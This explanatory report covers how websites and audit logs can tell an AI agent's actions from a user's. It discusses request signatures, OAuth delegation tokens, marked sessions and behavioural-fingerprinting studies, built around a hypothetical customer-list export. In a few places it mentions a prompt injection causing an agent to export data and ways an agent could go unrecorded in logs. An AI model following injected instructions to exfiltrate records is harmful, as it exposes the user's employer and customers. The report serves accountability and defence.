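A related proposal, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), defines the Signature Agent Card, a file in which operators can publish an agent's name, contact addresses, expected User-Agent string, purpose and expected number of requests. Its "trigger" field is set to "fetcher" for requests that a user initiates and "crawler" for autonomous scanning.

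The contact address would probably help Keller's employer most, since the employer may need to ask the agent's maker for records. The "trigger" field would help less because it describes how the agent generally operates, not whether Keller asked for this export. Operators also write their own cards, and almost every field is optional. The proposal is at an earlier stage than the signature draft. The working group has not adopted it, its privacy section is unfinished, and the current version expires on 28 December 2026.

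### Who signs and who checks

ChatGPT Work's cloud browser signs its outgoing requests, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. When the guide appeared around the start of August 2026, the browser could not log in to websites or make payments. Later that month, users became able to log in to sites through it, so signed requests can now come from a logged-in session. OpenAI now encourages sites to allow these requests at login and checkout.

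Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of many websites, checks request signatures and also signs the requests sent by Browser Rendering, its service that runs browsers for customers. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* named ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser as the first outside products in its "signed agent" category.

Amazon's hosted browser for agents gained signing as a preview in October 2025. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025) presented it as a way to avoid the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. An unsigned request can still come from this browser, because developers have to turn signing on, using a setting that AWS's *BrowserSigningConfigInput* defines as a yes or no. Even when it's on, according to AWS, signing doesn't work in new browser windows or contexts that the developer's code creates,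 because it depends on an extension that runs only in the default one.

OpenAI lists Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel as services that check its signatures automatically. Amazon's firewall began doing so in November 2025, when AWS (2025) announced that it would let verified agents through by default. This gives makers of cloud agents a reason to sign their requests. Makers of local agents have less reason, because sites are less likely to block requests from the user's own browser and IP address.

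OpenAI documents that its cloud browser signs requests, but it is not established that any of the main local agents does. The evidence on Comet, Claude in Chrome, Copilot in Edge and OpenAI's Chrome extension shows only that they work through the user's logged-in browser.

Few agent sessions carry a signature. Between July and September 2026, 2.3% of the agent sessions that Arkose Labs judged legitimate carried a verified Web Bot Auth signature (Hinton, *Most AI Agents Don't Say Who They Are*, 2026). The other 97.7% had no verified disclosure of identity (Lagonsin, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*, 2026).

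Arkose sells fraud and bot detection, so it benefits if websites conclude that they can't rely on agents to identify themselves. It measured traffic only at its own customers, which include Meta, Roblox and Expedia, and it published percentages without the underlying counts. It also decided itself which sessions came from agents and which were legitimate, based on their behaviour and browser environment. The true share without a signature would be higher if Arkose mistook some unsigned agents for people, and lower if it mistook some people for agents.

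The figure depends heavily on which agents people use. ChatGPT's agent signed 78.4% of its sessions and was the only one to sign at scale. If it signed its legitimate sessions at that rate, it accounted for at most about 3% of all legitimate agent sessions (2.3 divided by 78.4). Sessions from Meta's Muse grew more than thirtyfold in September. The figure could therefore change a great deal if the maker of one popular agent started signing.

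It is unclear why the rate for ChatGPT's agent was not closer to 100%, given that OpenAI says the browser signs its requests. Proxies may have removed the headers from some requests, or Arkose may have counted another OpenAI product under the same name.

Arkose's data also covers only sensitive steps such as logins, registrations, checkouts and password resets. It is good evidence that websites can't yet expect agents to sign login requests, but it doesn't measure how many exports or edits inside a session carry signatures.

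### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major say that it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A site can reasonably attribute a signature under chatgpt.com to OpenAI, but only because it already knows that OpenAI controls that domain. A criminal can register a domain, publish a key and produce equally valid signatures.

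If the 14:07 export request carried a valid signature from OpenAI, that would be strong evidence that it came through OpenAI's cloud browser, much stronger than a familiar User-Agent string. Keller's employer could then largely set aside the theory that she had exported the list in her everyday browser.

A signature still wouldn't show that the agent had clicked Export. Users can take control of this browser, and OpenAI describes the signing as applying to the browser's outgoing requests, so a click by Keller would presumably produce a signed request too. Cloudflare's public directory entry, *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*, lists the agent's access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control it.

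The signature doesn't include Keller's instruction either, so it would be equally valid whether she had asked for the export or a prompt injection had caused it. Kevin Gosschalk, Arkose's chief executive, told Hinton that a site also needs proof that a particular customer delegated the task, and needs to check that activity in the session resembles that customer's. Web Bot Auth leaves delegation to other proposals, including tokens that name both the user and the agent.

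The protocol also does not identify the user, by design. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person would let websites track that person, and suggest keys that represent a company, a role or a piece of automation. Two colleagues who use the same cloud agent could therefore send requests signed with the same key, and the application would have to tell them apart by their cookies.

A signature from a hosted browser may not even identify the agent's maker. Many companies run their own agents on Cloudflare's Browser Rendering, whose signature identifies the service, not the customer. A customer can use a separate key, as Cloudflare's own URL Scanner does. The draft also allows the agent and the remote browser to sign the same request. Together, the two signatures show that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent's operator authorised the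 browser to act for it.

A signature helps an investigator mainly by indicating which company to ask for a transcript. It will help less if the company can't read its users' instructions. Hinton reports that Meta plans to add end-to-end encryption to Muse, which would prevent even Meta from seeing what a user had asked Muse to do.

### Keys on the user's device

A cloud agent's provider controls the computer that signs the agent's requests. Kernel, another company that hosts browsers for agents, uses a Chrome extension to intercept every outgoing request and add the headers, according to its *Web Bot Auth*. An extension on Keller's laptop could do the same, but she and any malicious software on the laptop might be able to read the private key.

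If every copy of the extension contained the same key, one user could extract it and sign requests from any program. The maker would then have to remove the key from its directory, and every honest user's signatures would fail until their extension updated.

A separate key for each laptop would limit the damage from a theft. But that key would also identify the laptop's owner to every site that received a signature, which is the tracking that Meunier and Major warn about. The key directory could also grow to millions of entries, and the draft advises websites to reject directories with too many keys.

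Many laptops have a security chip that can use a key without revealing it. Storing the signing key there would prevent a thief from copying it, but malicious software running under Keller's account might still be able to use the chip to sign requests.

The agent's maker could instead keep the key on its own servers and sign each request there. The maker already sends the agent its instructions, so it could refuse to sign anything that did not follow from one of them. However, a single click can trigger several requests, and only the browser has their contents. The browser would have to send a description of each request to the maker's server and wait for a signature, which would slow the page down. The maker would also have to trust the browser's description.

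Even with a secure key, the software would have to decide which requests to sign. If it signed everything from Keller's browser, her own edit at 14:05 would look like the agent's. If it signed only requests from the agent's tab, it would still sign any caused by Keller's clicks in that tab, as well as those that some pages send on their own, for example to save a draft. A user who wanted to hide the agent could remove the extension that signs requests.

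A valid signature from a laptop would be weaker evidence than one from a cloud browser, unless the maker could show how it protected the key and how it chose which requests to sign.

### From the network edge to the audit log

Many websites use a content delivery network, a set of servers that delivers pages and filters traffic before it reaches the application. Companies that run these networks, such as Cloudflare and Akamai, usually check the signatures there. If a signature is valid, the network forwards the request and the application handles it like any other. If the application never receives the result of the check, its audit log will still show only that r.keller exported 4,000 records.

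Amazon's firewall labels each request as, for example, "verified", "invalid" or "expired", and AWS puts these labels in the firewall's own log. An investigator with access to both logs could try to match the export to a firewall entry by time, address and path. That might work if the export happened at a quiet moment, but it would be much harder if hundreds of employees were using the same database through one office proxy.

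The firewall may not have checked the export. Amazon charges for each request that this feature inspects, and Amazon's guide suggests that customers can save money by excluding sections of a site that only logged-in users can reach, since the firewall can catch bots at the login page. This is sensible for keeping bots out, but the firewall then produces no signature result for anything an agent does in those sections after it has been let in.

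Service providers also use different names for the same agent. Akamai and HUMAN call OpenAI's cloud browser "ChatGPT Agent", Vercel calls it "chatgpt-operator", and Cloudflare calls it "dots, OpenAI" in one menu and "ChatGPT Operator" in another. An investigator who searches for only one name could miss relevant entries.

To connect a signature to the export, the website has to pass the verification result along with the request. The draft allows this if the network and the application have a trusted channel. The network could put the result in its own header and delete any incoming header with the same name, so that an attacker can't write "verified" there. Classmethod's *I tried Dynamic Label Interpolation with AWS WAF* demonstrates how to add such headers with Amazon's firewall, using one rule to copy a whole group of bot labels into request headers. The demonstration had no application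 behind the firewall, so nothing stored the labels.

The application would then have to save the result with the action. If Keller had used a cloud agent, the entry could look like this:

```
time:              14:07:12
actor:             r.keller
action:            report.export
object:            report "All customers", 4,000 rows, CSV
session:           S-40772
signature_result:  verified
signature_agent:   https://agent.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory
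signature_key:     k7QdW2...
signed_parts:      @authority, @method, @path, signature-agent
```

The actor is still Keller, whose account authorised the export, but the entry now also identifies the key that signed the request. The list of signed parts matters because a signature that covered only the site's name would not be tied to this export.

The application could also check signatures itself, as long as the proxies in front of it preserve the three headers and don't change the signed parts of the request. If it saved the headers, the signed values and the public key, an outside expert could repeat the check later. The draft forbids signing with a secret that the agent and the website share, partly because either of them could then produce the signature. With a key pair, the website can't forge the agent's signature, so the saved copy could be useful evidence in a dispute between the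 two companies.

Keller's employer probably can't add any of these fields itself, because it rents the customer database and the vendor decides what the audit log contains. It could ask the vendor whether the service checks signatures inside logged-in sessions and whether customers can export the results. Many companies seem to need such evidence. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites a survey of 300 business leaders that Arkose conducted in February 2026, in which only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident.

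## Naming both the user and the agent

A request signature can show which company's agent sent a request, but not which user delegated the task. An OAuth access token, like those that registered programs use, can name both the agent and the user. If Keller's agent had presented such a token at 14:07, the customer database could have recorded that the agent exported the list for her.

### Impersonation and delegation

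*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways for a program to use a person's rights. In impersonation, any service that receives the program's token cannot tell the program from the user. In delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the service can see that the program represents the user.

A company may deliberately allow an agent to impersonate a user and limit the impersonation to a few minutes or a few functions. But the service's log then shows only the user. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation* gives the example of an agent that reads sales data from Salesforce with a user's stored token, so its access looks like the user's own. Auth0 sells login services and has a product for this problem, but its description agrees with the standard.

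An agent in Keller's logged-in browser has the same effect on the log, but nobody issued it a token, so even the company's login system may have no record of the agent.

A delegated token often takes the form of a JSON Web Token, a set of fields, called claims, that the issuer signs. One for Keller's agent might contain this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "aud": "https://crm.example",
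  "sub": "r.keller",
  "act": { "sub": "merge-agent" },
  "scope": "contacts.read contacts.write reports.export",
  "iat": 1789480920,
  "exp": 1789481820
}
```

The "iss" claim identifies the server that issued the token, and "aud" identifies the service that should accept it. The subject, "sub", is the user whose rights the agent is using. The actor claim, "act", identifies the agent, and without it this would be an impersonation token. The "scope" claim lists what the agent may do. The last two claims give the times of issue and expiry in seconds since 1970, here fifteen minutes apart.

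From this token, the database could write the following entry:

```
time:          14:07:12
actor:         merge-agent
on_behalf_of:  r.keller
action:        report.export
object:        report "All customers", 4,000 rows, CSV
token_issuer:  https://login.example
result:        success
```

This would be strong evidence that Keller didn't click Export herself, as long as only the agent could use the token. It wouldn't show that she wanted the export. If the token's scope had left out "reports.export", the database should have refused the request, and its log could have recorded the agent's failed attempt.

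Actor claims can also record a chain of actors. If the agent handed the export to a helper program, the helper would appear in "act", with "merge-agent" in a second "act" inside it. Jones and colleagues require the service to base its decision only on the token's main claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are included only for information, but they are still useful to an investigator.

### From registration to the log entry

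Several parties have to do their part before such an entry can exist:

1. An administrator or the agent's maker registers the agent with the authorization server, the system that issues tokens. The agent receives an identifier and credentials of its own.
2. Keller logs in and consents to the agent acting for her.
3. The agent asks for a token for the customer database. It sends a subject token, which represents Keller, and an actor token, which represents itself. The server checks both. Keller's token may also contain a "may_act" claim naming who is allowed to act for her. If the agent sends no actor token, it can get only an impersonation token.
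4. The database checks the issuer's signature, the expiry time, the intended service and the scope before it runs the export.
5. The database saves both identities in its audit log.

The last step is easy to overlook because the export works without it. An application written before agents existed might copy only "sub" into its actor field, and the log would again show r.keller alone. Kumar's (2026) draft on granting access to agents covers consent, limited tokens and delegation but leaves the storage of audit records to other specifications.

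The actor claim is useful even though OAuth already gives every registered program a client ID. McGuinness explains in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026) that one registration may serve many agents, so the client ID may not identify the one that acted. His draft keeps the registered program, the authorising user and the actor separate. It also has the service consider the user and the actor together, so the database could let Keller export records but refuse an export by her agent.

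His draft also adds a label for the kind of actor, because an actor claim can name a person. In the standard's example, an administrator acts for a user. McGuinness's *Standardize act across assertion grants and JWT access tokens* lists possible labels, including "user", "service" and "ai_agent". If the database logged the "ai_agent" label, a search of its log could find every action by an AI agent without using each agent's name.

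Someone who stole an agent's token could act under the agent's name. In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, Flanagan (2026), a digital identity consultant, compares an ordinary access token to cash because anyone who holds it can often use it. Flanagan describes how a service can instead require proof that the sender also holds a particular cryptographic key. OAuth has a mechanism for this, and in September 2026 its working group discussed another that uses HTTP Message Signatures, the standard Web Bot Auth builds on.

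Short lifetimes for delegated tokens also limit the damage. Cancelling the user's original token doesn't automatically cancel one that the agent obtained in exchange for it, so a delegated token that lasted for days could still work after Keller decided to stop the agent. One sample token in RFC 8693 lasts a minute.

Her consent in step 2 covers a range of actions, not each one individually. Auth0 suggests a separate approval for sensitive steps and gives an example similar to the 14:07 export. An agent tries to download a customer list from Salesforce, and the login system sends a notification to the user's phone. The agent gets a token for the export only if the user approves. An approval at 14:06 would be good evidence that Keller knew about the export. The approval would be in Auth0's log and the export in Salesforce's, so Auth0 advises attaching one identifier to the whole task to connect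 the two records.

### Why a session cookie names only the user

When Keller logs in to the customer database, the application links the session cookie to her account. An agent that later uses this cookie presents no credentials of its own, so the application has no second identity to record.

Most work on delegation concerns tokens. McGuinness's profile covers three types of signed token but not session cookies. In May 2026, Kühlewind and Birkholz proposed IETF work on auditing agents. In a mailing list reply, the engineer Kieran Sweeney (2026) asked for guidance on chains of delegation in which one step uses a cookie, an API key or a custom session token instead of OAuth.

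To mark an agent's session in its web interface, the application would need a second way to open one. Keller might choose "Start a session for an agent" in her account settings and select its permissions. The agent would prove its identity with its own key or token, and the application would give it a new cookie. The table of open sessions might then look like this:

| Session | Account | Agent | May export? | Expires |
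|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-40771 | r.keller | None | Yes | 18:00 |
| S-40774 | r.keller | merge-agent | No | 14:32 |

The application would also have to pass the agent's identity to the code that checks permissions and the code that writes the audit log. In an old application, both may accept only one account name.

Keller's tab and the agent's tab also share cookies, so the agent would need a separate profile or a browser that keeps each tab's cookies separate. Marked sessions would be easiest to introduce for cloud agents, which already have their own cookies. They would be hardest to introduce for an extension in the user's everyday browser, where the application also has the least other evidence of who acted.

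An agent would not have to use the marked session. Keller could let it work in her ordinary one, which takes fewer steps and has more permissions, so an action in an unmarked session could still be an agent's. And if she took over the agent's browser and clicked Export, the log would record her click as the agent's.

### Tokens, accounts and marked sessions compared

An employer could also give the agent an account of its own. The three designs differ in what they record and in who has to do the work:

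| Design | The log names | Works on web pages? | Work required | How the log could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated token | User and agent | Usually not, since pages expect a cookie | The application needs an API and a log that store both identities | A thief with a copied token may look like the agent |
| Separate account | Agent | Yes, through the normal login page | The employer pays for and maintains another account | The entry doesn't show who gave the agent its task |
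| Marked browser session | User and agent | Yes | The vendor changes the login, session and audit code | The user's clicks in that session look like the agent's |

A separate account for the agent is the only one of these options that an employer can usually set up without waiting for the application's vendor. The log then shows that software acted but not which person it acted for, as with a service account for Okta Workflows. If ten employees share the agent, its account also needs enough permissions for all ten, so the agent might export records for an employee who couldn't export them directly. Creating a separate agent account for each employee, such as "r.keller-agent", avoids both problems but doubles the number of accounts to maintain.

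Where an application has a good API, a delegated token is the better choice because it names both the user and the agent and can give the agent fewer permissions than the user has. But many employers use browser agents precisely because an application has no suitable API. In those cases a marked session would be the closest equivalent, but the vendors of neglected business software are the least likely to add support for marked sessions.

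### Datadog's Audit Trail

Some services already record both the user and the agent when the agent is their own. Datadog's software for monitoring computer systems includes AI agents that investigate faults and answer questions. According to Datadog's *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization*, when one of these agents acts for a user, the audit log records the agent in fields beginning with `@usr` and the authorising user in fields beginning with `@delegator`.

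This can surprise someone who is used to finding a person under `@usr`. A search for one employee's ID there returns only what the employee did directly. To include the actions of agents working for that employee, an investigator has to search both groups of fields:

```
(@usr.id:<USER_ID> OR @delegator.id:<USER_ID>)
```

Another field records the agent's mode, which is "interactive" if a user was present and approved the action, or "autonomous" if the agent responded to a system event without a user. Datadog's security analyst agent runs autonomously, so its entries correctly have no delegator.

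Datadog's log includes the mode and the user when someone uses the company's chat agent, Bits Chat, on its own page. It doesn't yet include these fields when someone opens Bits Chat in the panel beside another page, or for agents that customers make with Datadog's Agent Builder. An investigator therefore can't treat an entry without a mode as proof that a person acted.

Datadog can identify its own agents because it runs both the agents and the log. It lists outside agents as "Not tracked" because the log doesn't distinguish their use of API keys and other tokens from ordinary use. If Keller's browser agent opened Datadog with her cookie, the log would presumably show only her. On any service that labels its own assistant, the label is good evidence that the assistant acted, but an unlabeled action could still have come from another company's browser agent.

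### Proposals at the November 2026 IETF meeting

Standards for outside agents are at an early stage. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth and many other standards, has received more proposals than its volunteers can easily read. In June 2026, George Fletcher told the OAuth working group that he had found 32 drafts about agents from the previous six months, including seven on how delegation should work. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), he argued that agents need something more capable than a subject claim and an actor claim, and he identified auditing as a gap. Pieter Kasselman, another participant, distinguished fixes for existing systems from infrastructure changes that could take nearly a decade.

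*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes the quicker route, which is to apply existing standards to agents. Employees of OpenAI, which makes agents, and Okta, which keeps login records, helped write this draft, but the companies' products don't necessarily follow it.

The subject came up in several sessions when the IETF met in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports on a joint session of the OAuth group and WIMSE, which works on identities for software. Participants discussed whether an OAuth client ID refers to a program or to one running copy of it. For Keller's employer, the answer determines whether an entry identifies the agent product or the copy on her laptop.

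Another session was about auditing alone. Kühlewind (2026) requested it in May in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, arguing that existing logs and authorization systems lack a common way to connect what a user wanted with what an agent did. The IETF declined that request in July, but the session was on the November programme. It was a "birds of a feather" meeting, which the IETF uses to find out whether a topic deserves a working group. The agenda excluded presentations of particular solutions and gave time to privacy, the difference between logging and auditing, three use cases and a proposed charter. It shows only what the organisers planned, so a working group may or may not follow.

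*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), the proposal behind the session, goes further than an actor claim. It gives the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user's agent contacted a booking agency's agent, which contacted an airline's agent, and the user can't tell which one made the mistake.

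The four proposed types of record cover what the user and agent wrote to each other, what the agent did, what authority one party gave another, and how permissions changed. Each party writes its own records, and a shared identifier links them. In Keller's case, the record of the export would point back to her request to merge duplicates, showing which task the export belonged to. This might not reveal a prompt injection, because an agent that followed malicious text during the merge would probably link the export to the same request.

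The service's record matters because the design doesn't rely on the agent to report its own actions truthfully. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the design can't help if the service refuses to keep records or if all the operators collude.

Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample token also shows why a common format is needed. It has the agent as the subject and lists the user in a separate chain, whereas RFC 8693's delegation examples have the user as the subject. An application that copied only the subject into its log would record the agent under the first layout and Keller under the second. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe their field names as placeholders, so their layout may change.

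### Tracking people through their agents

Flanagan objects that identifying agents could expose the people who use them, because separate services could use the identifiers to connect one person's activities. An agent may also reveal more than a browser does, because its instructions contain the person's purpose. Several visits to airline websites show an interest in flying, while an instruction might show that the person has a medical condition and is travelling to a job interview that their employer doesn't know about.

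The customer database already records Keller's account, so she loses little privacy if the log adds the name of a widely used agent. The risk is greater if the name is unique to the copy on her laptop and the agent gives it to every site. The database's operator, an airline and a pharmacy could then link her activities by comparing their logs, even if she used a different email address at each. For an audit log within one application, her account and the product's name will often be enough. A separate identifier for each copy helps mainly when one user runs several agents at once.

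Flanagan also notes that a service can sometimes check an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. Jones and colleagues allow for this in RFC 8693, which recommends putting only the necessary data in a token and mentions anonymous or pseudonymous users. That could suit a shop that only needs to know that a customer approved a payment, but Keller's employer needs to know whose authority the agent used.

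Kühlewind and Birkholz admit that the identifier linking their records could also link a user's activity across services. They suggest several ways to reveal less:

- An agent can use a different identifier at each service. The database and the airline then can't match their logs by comparing identifiers, but whoever issued them may be able to.
- The linking identifier can travel in encrypted form, so that services store it but only a chosen auditor can read it. Users then have to trust the auditor.
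- A record can contain a hash of a message instead of the message itself. An investigator can check a saved copy against the hash but can't recover the text if nobody kept it.
- A company can replace the earlier part of a delegation chain with a meaningless identifier when a request leaves its systems, and keep the key to that identifier in its own records.

Prasad and colleagues, in a draft submitted to the IETF on chains of actors, propose tokens that can show every actor in the chain, some of them or only the current one. If Keller's agent used a helper for the export, a token showing only the current actor would name the helper but not the agent that called it. This would reveal less to the database about how her company works, but make the database's log less useful for tracing the export.

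These designs make an investigation depend more on whoever holds the missing information. If Keller's employer replaced her agent's identifier before sending a request to an outside supplier, the supplier would have to ask the employer which agent the request came from. The employer could answer only if it had kept a record connecting the replacement identifier to the original.

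## Inferring an agent from fingerprints and behaviour

When an agent sends neither a signature nor a token of its own, a website can only infer its presence. It may be able to do so from a browser fingerprint, the combination of browser and device properties that a site can read, or from a behavioural fingerprint, the pattern of typing, scrolling and pointer movement. If the customer database had recorded the pointer's movement at 14:07, that record would have been some evidence of whether Keller or her agent clicked Export.

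Agents are harder to recognise than older bots because they can use nearly all the interfaces that people and ordinary bots use. According to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), it is still unclear whether agent traffic has distinctive observable patterns. Several other 2026 studies did find such patterns, mostly on websites the researchers had built for the purpose.

### What a site can observe

The evidence arrives in roughly this order:

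1. The connection gives the site an IP address.
2. Before encryption starts, the browser sends a message listing the encryption methods it supports. This is part of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. A tool called JA4 condenses the message into a short code that often differs between programs.
3. Each request carries headers, such as the User-Agent string and the user's preferred languages.
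4. A script in the page can read browser properties, including screen size, fonts, time zone and the number of processor cores.
5. The same script can record the time of every key press, scroll, click and pointer movement.

A site receives the IP address, the TLS message and the headers with every visit, but it has to add a script to its pages to collect browser properties and behaviour.

When an agent runs locally, every signal except its behaviour mostly describes the user's own computer. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six agents and several older tools to test sites and matched 1,383 visits to their fingerprints (*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*). Claude's Chrome extension produced the same three TLS fingerprints as a person using the same version of Chrome.

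Cloud agents were easier to spot, but not always by their IP address. ChatGPT's agent had a TLS fingerprint that no other tool in the study produced, and a reputation service classed 88% of its addresses as belonging to hosting companies. That figure was 2% or less for the cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern in their standard modes, because they routed their traffic through home internet connections. An address from a home internet provider therefore does not rule out a cloud browser.

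Fayolle and colleagues conclude that a site could distinguish all six agents from people by combining addresses, TLS, headers and browser properties. However, their human visits came from only two machines, while a real site would have to separate agents from thousands of people with different computers.

### The FP-Agent study

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) ran a larger test that included behaviour. They built a website where agents had to book a flight, add keyboards to a shopping cart, and post a summary of a forum discussion. Seven agents performed about 1,000 runs each, divided among the three tasks. Five were commercial products (the since-retired Atlas, ChatGPT agent, Claude in Chrome, Comet and Manus), and two were open source (Browser Use and Skyvern).

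For comparison, 56 undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, contributing 546 runs. Each visitor received a separate web address, so the researchers knew who or what had produced every record.

A script collected 418 browser features and 50 behavioural features. The researchers trained an XGBoost classifier, which combines many small decision trees, on 80% of the runs. The classifier then assigned each remaining run to one of the seven agents or to a person.

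They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of runs given a label, such as "Comet", that really belong to it. Recall is the share of Comet's runs that receive that label. The formula is:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

An F1 of 1 means no mistakes. These are the averages across the classes:

| Evidence | Agents only | Agents and people | Task absent from training |
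|---|---|---|---|
| Browser features | 0.80 | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.9993 | 0.9994 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

The browser features did worst because they often identified the computer instead of the agent. On the researchers' Mac, Atlas, Browser Use and Claude could all produce the same fingerprint. The classifier labelled it Atlas, since Atlas had produced it in every run.

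No student shared a fingerprint with an agent, but the students and the agents used different computers. Wang and colleagues caution that people and agents could share fingerprints in practice. Keller and the agent almost certainly would, because they use the same browser on the same laptop.

Behaviour differed much more clearly. The typing figures below are averages in milliseconds:

| Visitor | Delay between keys | Time each key stayed down |
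|---|---|---|
| Students | 120 | 97 |
| Manus | 1.4 | 53 |
| Skyvern | 9.5 | 11 |
| Browser Use | 5.3 | 10 |
| Claude, when told to type | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Atlas, ChatGPT agent, Comet | Pasted the text | Not comparable |

The students' timing also varied far more, and they often pressed one key before releasing the previous one. Claude normally filled a field in one step, without key presses. In the forum task, where the prompt told every agent to type its reply, only Claude switched to typing. An agent's typing pattern can therefore change with the user's instructions.

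Pointer movement was the simplest way to tell people from agents. A student's pointer produced a continuous stream of positions on its way to a button, while an agent's produced a single movement event at the button, followed immediately by the click. The agents also scrolled in jumps. Some went straight to a particular element, and others moved down the page in short bursts, probably because they were working from screenshots.

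The classifier did worse when the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third. With behaviour alone, F1 fell to 0.63 for flight booking, 0.74 for shopping and 0.80 for the forum. The same agent types and scrolls differently on a form full of dates and menus than on a discussion page.

Adding browser features brought F1 back to at least 0.93. But those features came from the same test computers in every task, so they could still help identify an agent when its behaviour changed. They would help much less in Keller's browser, where the result for behaviour alone is the better guide. Some of the errors may have been confusion between two agents, which would matter less to her than confusion between an agent and a person. The published averages for this test don't separate these two kinds of error.

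### Cloudflare's controls and Precursor

Wang and colleagues also turned on two free Cloudflare controls for blocking AI bots and sent the seven agents to their site again. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself, and the other six finished their tasks.

Cloudflare blocked requests from ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User, but these came from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, and Claude and Comet kept working in the local browser. A site owner who saw these blocks in a log might have wrongly thought that the agents had failed.

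The researchers' classifier detected all seven agents, but the comparison with Cloudflare's controls favours it. The researchers had trained it on those agents and that website, while Cloudflare's controls have to work on any site. The test covered only the free controls, so it provides little evidence about Cloudflare's paid detection.

Cloudflare has since added Precursor, a product that relies on behaviour. It began rolling out to all customers on 13 July, according to Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026). Elmore and Wolters explain in *Introducing Precursor* that it adds a script to a site's pages and records pointer movement, keyboard timing, changes of focus and whether the page is visible. Cloudflare checks these signals against one another throughout the session, for example to confirm that keyboard events occur only when the user has selected a text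 field.

Elmore and Wolters of Cloudflare argue that software can look human for a moment but struggles to do so for a whole session. That is plausible, and the classifier in the FP-Agent study also improved with time, although its accuracy using behaviour alone levelled off after about three minutes. But the announcement gives no error rates for Precursor, so readers cannot tell how often it would mistake a person for an agent.

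### The test with four kinds of evidence

*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used fewer runs but more kinds of evidence. It tested the open-source agents AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, along with agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, running each agent 30 times. It also recorded 30 people and 90 sessions by three conventional web crawlers.

The test site had seven pages designed to reveal differences in how visitors behave. On one page, a button appeared only when the pointer hovered over a panel. On another, a message arrived between 1.5 and 3 seconds after a click, to test whether the visitor would wait for it. A third was a quiz whose answer buttons had hidden labels that didn't match their visible text.

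The researchers again used decision trees, training on 29 runs of each kind and testing on the one left out, until they had tested every run. The average F1 scores were:

| Evidence | F1 |
|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 0.85 |
| TLS and connection settings | 0.74 |
| Headers | 0.79 |
| Behaviour | 1.00 |
| All four | 1.00 |

The two perfect scores, both with 100% accuracy, cover only agents and people, because the crawlers ran no scripts and left no behavioural record.

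The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI looked almost identical at the network level, but they could be told apart by their typing and pointer movement. The classifier never correctly identified a Gemini run when it used only TLS data or only headers.

A site that wants to stop an agent can't wait until the visit ends, so Kang and colleagues also tested partial records. After three requests, the combined evidence gave an F1 above 60%. That might be enough for a site to show a visitor a different page, but it would be poor evidence in a dispute.

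The perfect score partly reflects the test site. The behavioural features included which pages a visitor had reached, and four of the six agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs. The classifier could use that omission, which wouldn't exist on an ordinary website. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may vary with the site's design.

All the human participants used the researchers' laptop, which protected their privacy but gave them nearly the same technical fingerprint. A classifier could therefore identify a user as human partly by recognising the laptop. When the researchers removed features that might reveal the source computer, the F1 score for identifying humans from TLS fell from 0.97 to 0.84, while the score from behaviour was still perfect.

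| | Wang and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 7 | 6 |
| Runs per agent | About 1,000 | 30 |
| People | 56 students, 546 runs | 30 participants |
| People's computers | Their own | The researchers' laptop |
| Conventional crawlers | None | 3 |
| Evidence | Browser properties and behaviour | Request timing, TLS, headers and behaviour |
| Test on an unseen task | Yes | No |
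| Test on later agent versions | No | No |

Both studies found that behaviour was the best evidence, and this agreement is more persuasive than either study's perfect score. But Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT's agent pasted text, while Kang and colleagues recorded about 40 to 70 key presses per session from it. OpenAI may have changed the agent between the tests, or the agent may have acted differently because the pages were different. For Claude, one study tested the Chrome extension and the other tested the computer-use tool. A site that has learned to recognise one of these may not recognise the other.

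### Students, test sites and known agents

Undergraduates probably use computers more quickly and uniformly than the general population, so they are a poor guide to how a classifier would treat a 60-year-old accountant or someone who types with one hand. The FP-Agent study also collected several runs from each student. Unless the researchers kept each student's runs together when they split the data, they tested the classifier partly on students whose habits it had already learned.

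On a purpose-built site, the researchers know exactly who did what, which they can't on a real site. But every visitor follows the same instructions on the same pages, whereas Keller opens the customer database every day. She may use keyboard shortcuts, go straight to the right menu and paste text from a spreadsheet, all of which would make her look more like an agent.

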